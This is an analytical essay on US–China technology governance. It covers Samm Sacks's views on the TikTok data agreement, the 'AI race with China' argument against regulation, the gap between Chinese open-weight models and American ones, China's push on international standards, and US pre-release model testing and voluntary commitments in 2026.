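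When Sacks spoke to ChinaTalk in January 2023, TikTok was negotiating an agreement to deal with both worries. It was negotiating with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks. Sacks had not seen the text and based her description on conversations and her experience of similar deals.

The American software company Oracle would store US users' data in its cloud and control what left it, including direct messages to people in other countries. Outside monitors vetted by CFIUS would also check those transfers. Oracle, third-party auditors and an oversight board independent of TikTok and ByteDance would verify the recommendation algorithm's code.

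Sacks called the TikTok agreement "the blueprint for what the future looks like". She expected multinational companies in China, Europe and elsewhere to need a local partner that controls their data and can check what content they promote. She saw similarities with Apple's cloud agreement in China's Guizhou province and with one between Microsoft and Deutsche Telekom. She declined to say whether the agreement would satisfy TikTok's critics.

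Her host, Jordan Schneider, thought TikTok was too toxic in Congress for the deal to survive. He was right in the short run, since Congress passed a law in 2024 that required ByteDance to sell the American business or face a ban. But the joint venture that took over the US app in January 2026 revived much of the structure Sacks described. Oracle owns part of the venture, which is responsible for both the data and the recommendation algorithm.

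Sacks did not compare the proposed checks with China's algorithm registry. The American plan called for much closer inspection than the registry does, but of far fewer services. TikTok's auditors would have examined its code, which companies in China apparently do not have to hand over. But the plan covered only one foreign-owned app, and not the feeds of Instagram or YouTube, while the registry covers every service in mainland China with the power to influence public opinion.

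Shazeda Ahmed found that China's ban on discriminatory pricing lacked a similar role for an outsider with the right to look inside the company. But code alone would not have settled the matter, because what a feed promotes also depends on the data the algorithm learned from and on how users behave. The auditors would have had to study the algorithm's output as well.

Sacks said the American approach was narrow because it treated social media as a Chinese threat and left other problems unsolved. Meta could still sell its users' data on the open market, she said, and misinformation was still rampant on American platforms.

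### What the word "China" does in Washington

By spring 2026 Sacks had a broader complaint about how Washington makes policy. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, she said it was an open secret that people in Washington could "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

The article describes how technology companies and investors have used the idea of a race with China to win defence contracts and resist regulation. In 2024, for instance, a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for powerful AI models, would let China take the lead. These examples are good evidence that companies find the argument useful, but it could still be true. Sacks was questioning motives when she wanted people to ask "who and what agendas does rivalry serve". At a Johns Hopkins conference that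 April, she answered that it serves "specific actors and specific interests", according to *The China Debate We're Not Having* (Kuo, 2026). One could ask the same question of Sacks, who has advised companies with business in China.

She also gave Transformer an example of the harm. She was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in summer 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant at one meeting said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. That is one person's account, but the mechanism is plausible, because officials in either country can cite the other's ambitions as a reason to delay safety measures.

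Sacks returned to the conference in July 2026 and then recorded a Sinica episode in Beijing with Paul Triolo, a technology consultant. The episode's outline includes a very similar claim, that each side's focus on national security leaves its trust-and-safety advocates short of resources. It also includes the view that none of Washington's options for shutting out Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, fits the problem. The outline does not attribute either point to Sacks or Triolo.

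Her signed piece from the same trip, in DigiChina's *Forum*, is a more reliable guide to her own thinking, though it consists mostly of questions. She attended sessions on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user with some independence. She asked whether agents should have legal status and liability, whether humanoid robots should carry an ID from manufacture to end of life, and whether agents from different countries should be able to work together, and under whose technical standards. She also asked what governments should do when agents strain the usual limits of data protection, such as requiring consent and collecting no more data than necessary. The privacy law she recommended to Congress depends on similar limits, so the question is also difficult for her own proposal.

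Sacks has been more definite about Chinese open-weight models. According to Semafor's *Chinese open weight models reignite AI safety debate*, she argued that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server, not on who made the model. An American company that runs a Chinese model on its own machines does not send its customers' data to China. In her case against app bans, she also looks at where the data can go.

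But Sacks's answer does not cover the content of a model's output. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) report in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that Chinese models reflect the political content of their approved training data even after researchers download them and remove the basic filters.

### Whether regulation costs a country the race

People have argued since at least ChatGPT's first year that competition with China makes it too risky for the United States to regulate AI. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Senate that one "peril" of regulation was that it might slow American industry and let China or someone else get ahead. President Trump was still using the argument in May 2026, when he cancelled an executive order on AI hours before the signing. He told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, as Sheehan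 recounts.

Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding answered Altman in Foreign Affairs with *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023). According to CSET, they thought the fear was overblown because China's language models lagged behind American ones and relied heavily on American research. They gave WuDao 2.0 and Baidu's Ernie Bot as examples of hype. WuDao 2.0, a Chinese system famous for its size, combined several models, which inflated its count of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and Ernie Bot had disappointed. They also listed China's own strict rules among the things holding its developers back.

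This last point is awkward for their conclusion, because if strict rules slowed Chinese companies, they could presumably slow American ones too. The authors could reply that the United States was far enough ahead to withstand a slowdown, but that reply depended on the size of its lead, which has shrunk.

In June 2026 David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser (not Samm Sacks), put the gap at six to nine months, according to Moriarty's *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026). The following month the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) notes that independent measures place the model within one generation of the American frontier. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models as of 3 December.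 That comparison excludes the stronger models that American labs have not released. Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

Sheehan draws a lesson from China's rules that is the opposite of what Altman's warning suggests. For four years, he writes, China has had the most extensive and burdensome AI regulations in the world, and in that time its companies largely caught up. When the generative AI measures took effect in 2023, the best Chinese models were far behind and the gap looked likely to widen. Sheehan gives most of the credit for catching up to researchers, capital and engineering, and does not say that the rules helped. He thinks they did less damage than they might have because Beijing wrote them narrowly, revised them often and left the details to technical standards that companies helped to shape.

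The Chinese case is strong evidence that a heavily regulated industry can compete. It is much weaker evidence that regulation does the industry no harm, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be without the rules and the delays they caused.

The rules also place few limits on what a laboratory does before it offers a model to the public. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, who also wrote for the DigiChina forum, describes China's requirements on foundation models, the general models that companies build products on, as "modest". China's experience is therefore most relevant to American proposals for testing before release, and much less relevant to proposals for limits on training.

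Another argument for regulation is that it would help the United States keep its lead. ChinaTechNews's *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) describes an analysis arguing that China's advances are closely tied to the pace of American progress, so slower progress in the United States would mean slower progress in China. One contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026) partly supports this premise, arguing that Chinese labs take their idea of the frontier from Silicon Valley and gain some of their capability through distillation, or training on the output of its models. The same contributor thought in June that the gap was widening, shortly before Kimi K3 came out. As Chinese labs get closer to the frontier, they depend less on having a leader to follow, which weakens the argument.

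### The contest over other countries' rules

Wong and Fedasiuk, both of the American Enterprise Institute, worry that the United States could stay ahead on technology and still lose markets, because other countries may adopt rules modelled on China's.

They describe three channels. China filed 505 proposals in 2025 with the international bodies that set technical standards. It also signs agreements with groups of countries, such as a plan with Southeast Asian governments for an AI safety network. They consider infrastructure the most important channel. Chinese companies have invested or contracted more than $22 billion in digital projects across 106 countries since 2017. A government that buys its data centres from Huawei and takes advice from Chinese consultants may find it convenient to adopt Chinese rules too.

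Chinese models would already comply with such rules. American developers would have to build a special version for each market, stay out, or censor their products. Wong and Fedasiuk compare this choice to Google's in China, where the company censored its search results from 2006 and withdrew in 2010. As an example of what compliance involves, they describe a Chinese technical standard under which a developer samples 4,000 items from each body of training text and must reject the source if more than five percent contain "illegal and negative" information.

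Their case is weakest on adoption. They cite joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia and efforts to translate Chinese standards for the region, but they name no country that has copied the training-data checks or the registry. They concede that Chinese engagement so far may have been more performative than substantive. In July 2026 China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, and Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes Beijing as using the strength of its latest models to promote its own vision of AI governance. Kendra Schaefer told DigiChina that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies had not been very successful. She finds this offer more attractive than most but wants to see a broader range of countries join.

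Sacks does not appear to have answered Wong and Fedasiuk directly, but she would have little reason to dispute their main point. She warned the House in 2023 that American inaction would give the Chinese Communist Party more room to set the rules, and that the two countries were increasingly competing in third countries. As a remedy, Sacks wanted a domestic law first and then a coalition of like-minded governments, whereas Wong and Fedasiuk want Washington to compete inside the multilateral bodies it has neglected, and warn against working only with like-minded partners. Her approach would give American diplomats a law to point to, but unlike theirs it depends on Congress, which did not pass the privacy bill she recommended.

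Sacks would probably object to the word "offensive" in the paper's title. Some of what China offers, such as training places and computing power, is useful to poorer countries whatever Beijing's motives are, and a warning about Chinese influence does not provide those countries with an alternative.

### American rules in late 2026

The United States still has no federal counterpart to China's three AI rules, but Washington has become much more involved in the release of new models. A shorter version of the order that Trump cancelled in May became policy in June. It sets up a voluntary programme in which the government tests powerful models 30 days before their release, rather than the 90 days in the earlier draft. The main concern was cybersecurity, after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release publicly.

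Ten days later the government put Anthropic's two most capable models under export controls. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026), which invited Sacks to discuss the decision, calls it the first time officials treated a frontier model itself, rather than the chips it runs on, as a controlled item. The government lifted the controls on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that such interventions amount to licensing in practice, although the June order disclaims any licensing requirement.

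On 29 September, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

China's government is no longer the only one that examines models before the public can use them, or that holds one back. A legal difference remains, because a Chinese provider has a binding duty to file, while an American one has made a promise. How much that difference matters to a company is less clear since June, when Anthropic learned that the U.S. government had other laws it could use.

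Chinese officials still test mainly whether a chatbot gives acceptable answers on politics and other sensitive subjects, while the American programme looks for dangerous capabilities such as hacking. China's testing may move closer to the American approach. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, another DigiChina contributor, notes that Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai in July contained his first known warning specifically about losing control of AI. Schaefer expects more testing of capabilities before release.

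The difference in scope between the two countries' rules has changed least. China has national rules for feeds, deepfakes, chatbots and the algorithms that dispatch couriers. A contributor to ChinaFile points out that China has extended its older system of internet control, while the United States has mostly left such matters to the market, lawsuits and existing agencies, much as it did with the internet. Neither the June order nor the accord changes that for American couriers or TikTok users.

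The United States compares less well with China on openness than one might expect. The CAC publishes the names of generative AI services that have completed their filings, but not the test results or the names of services that failed. The Information reported in November that the Trump administration was refusing to release information about its own testing framework.
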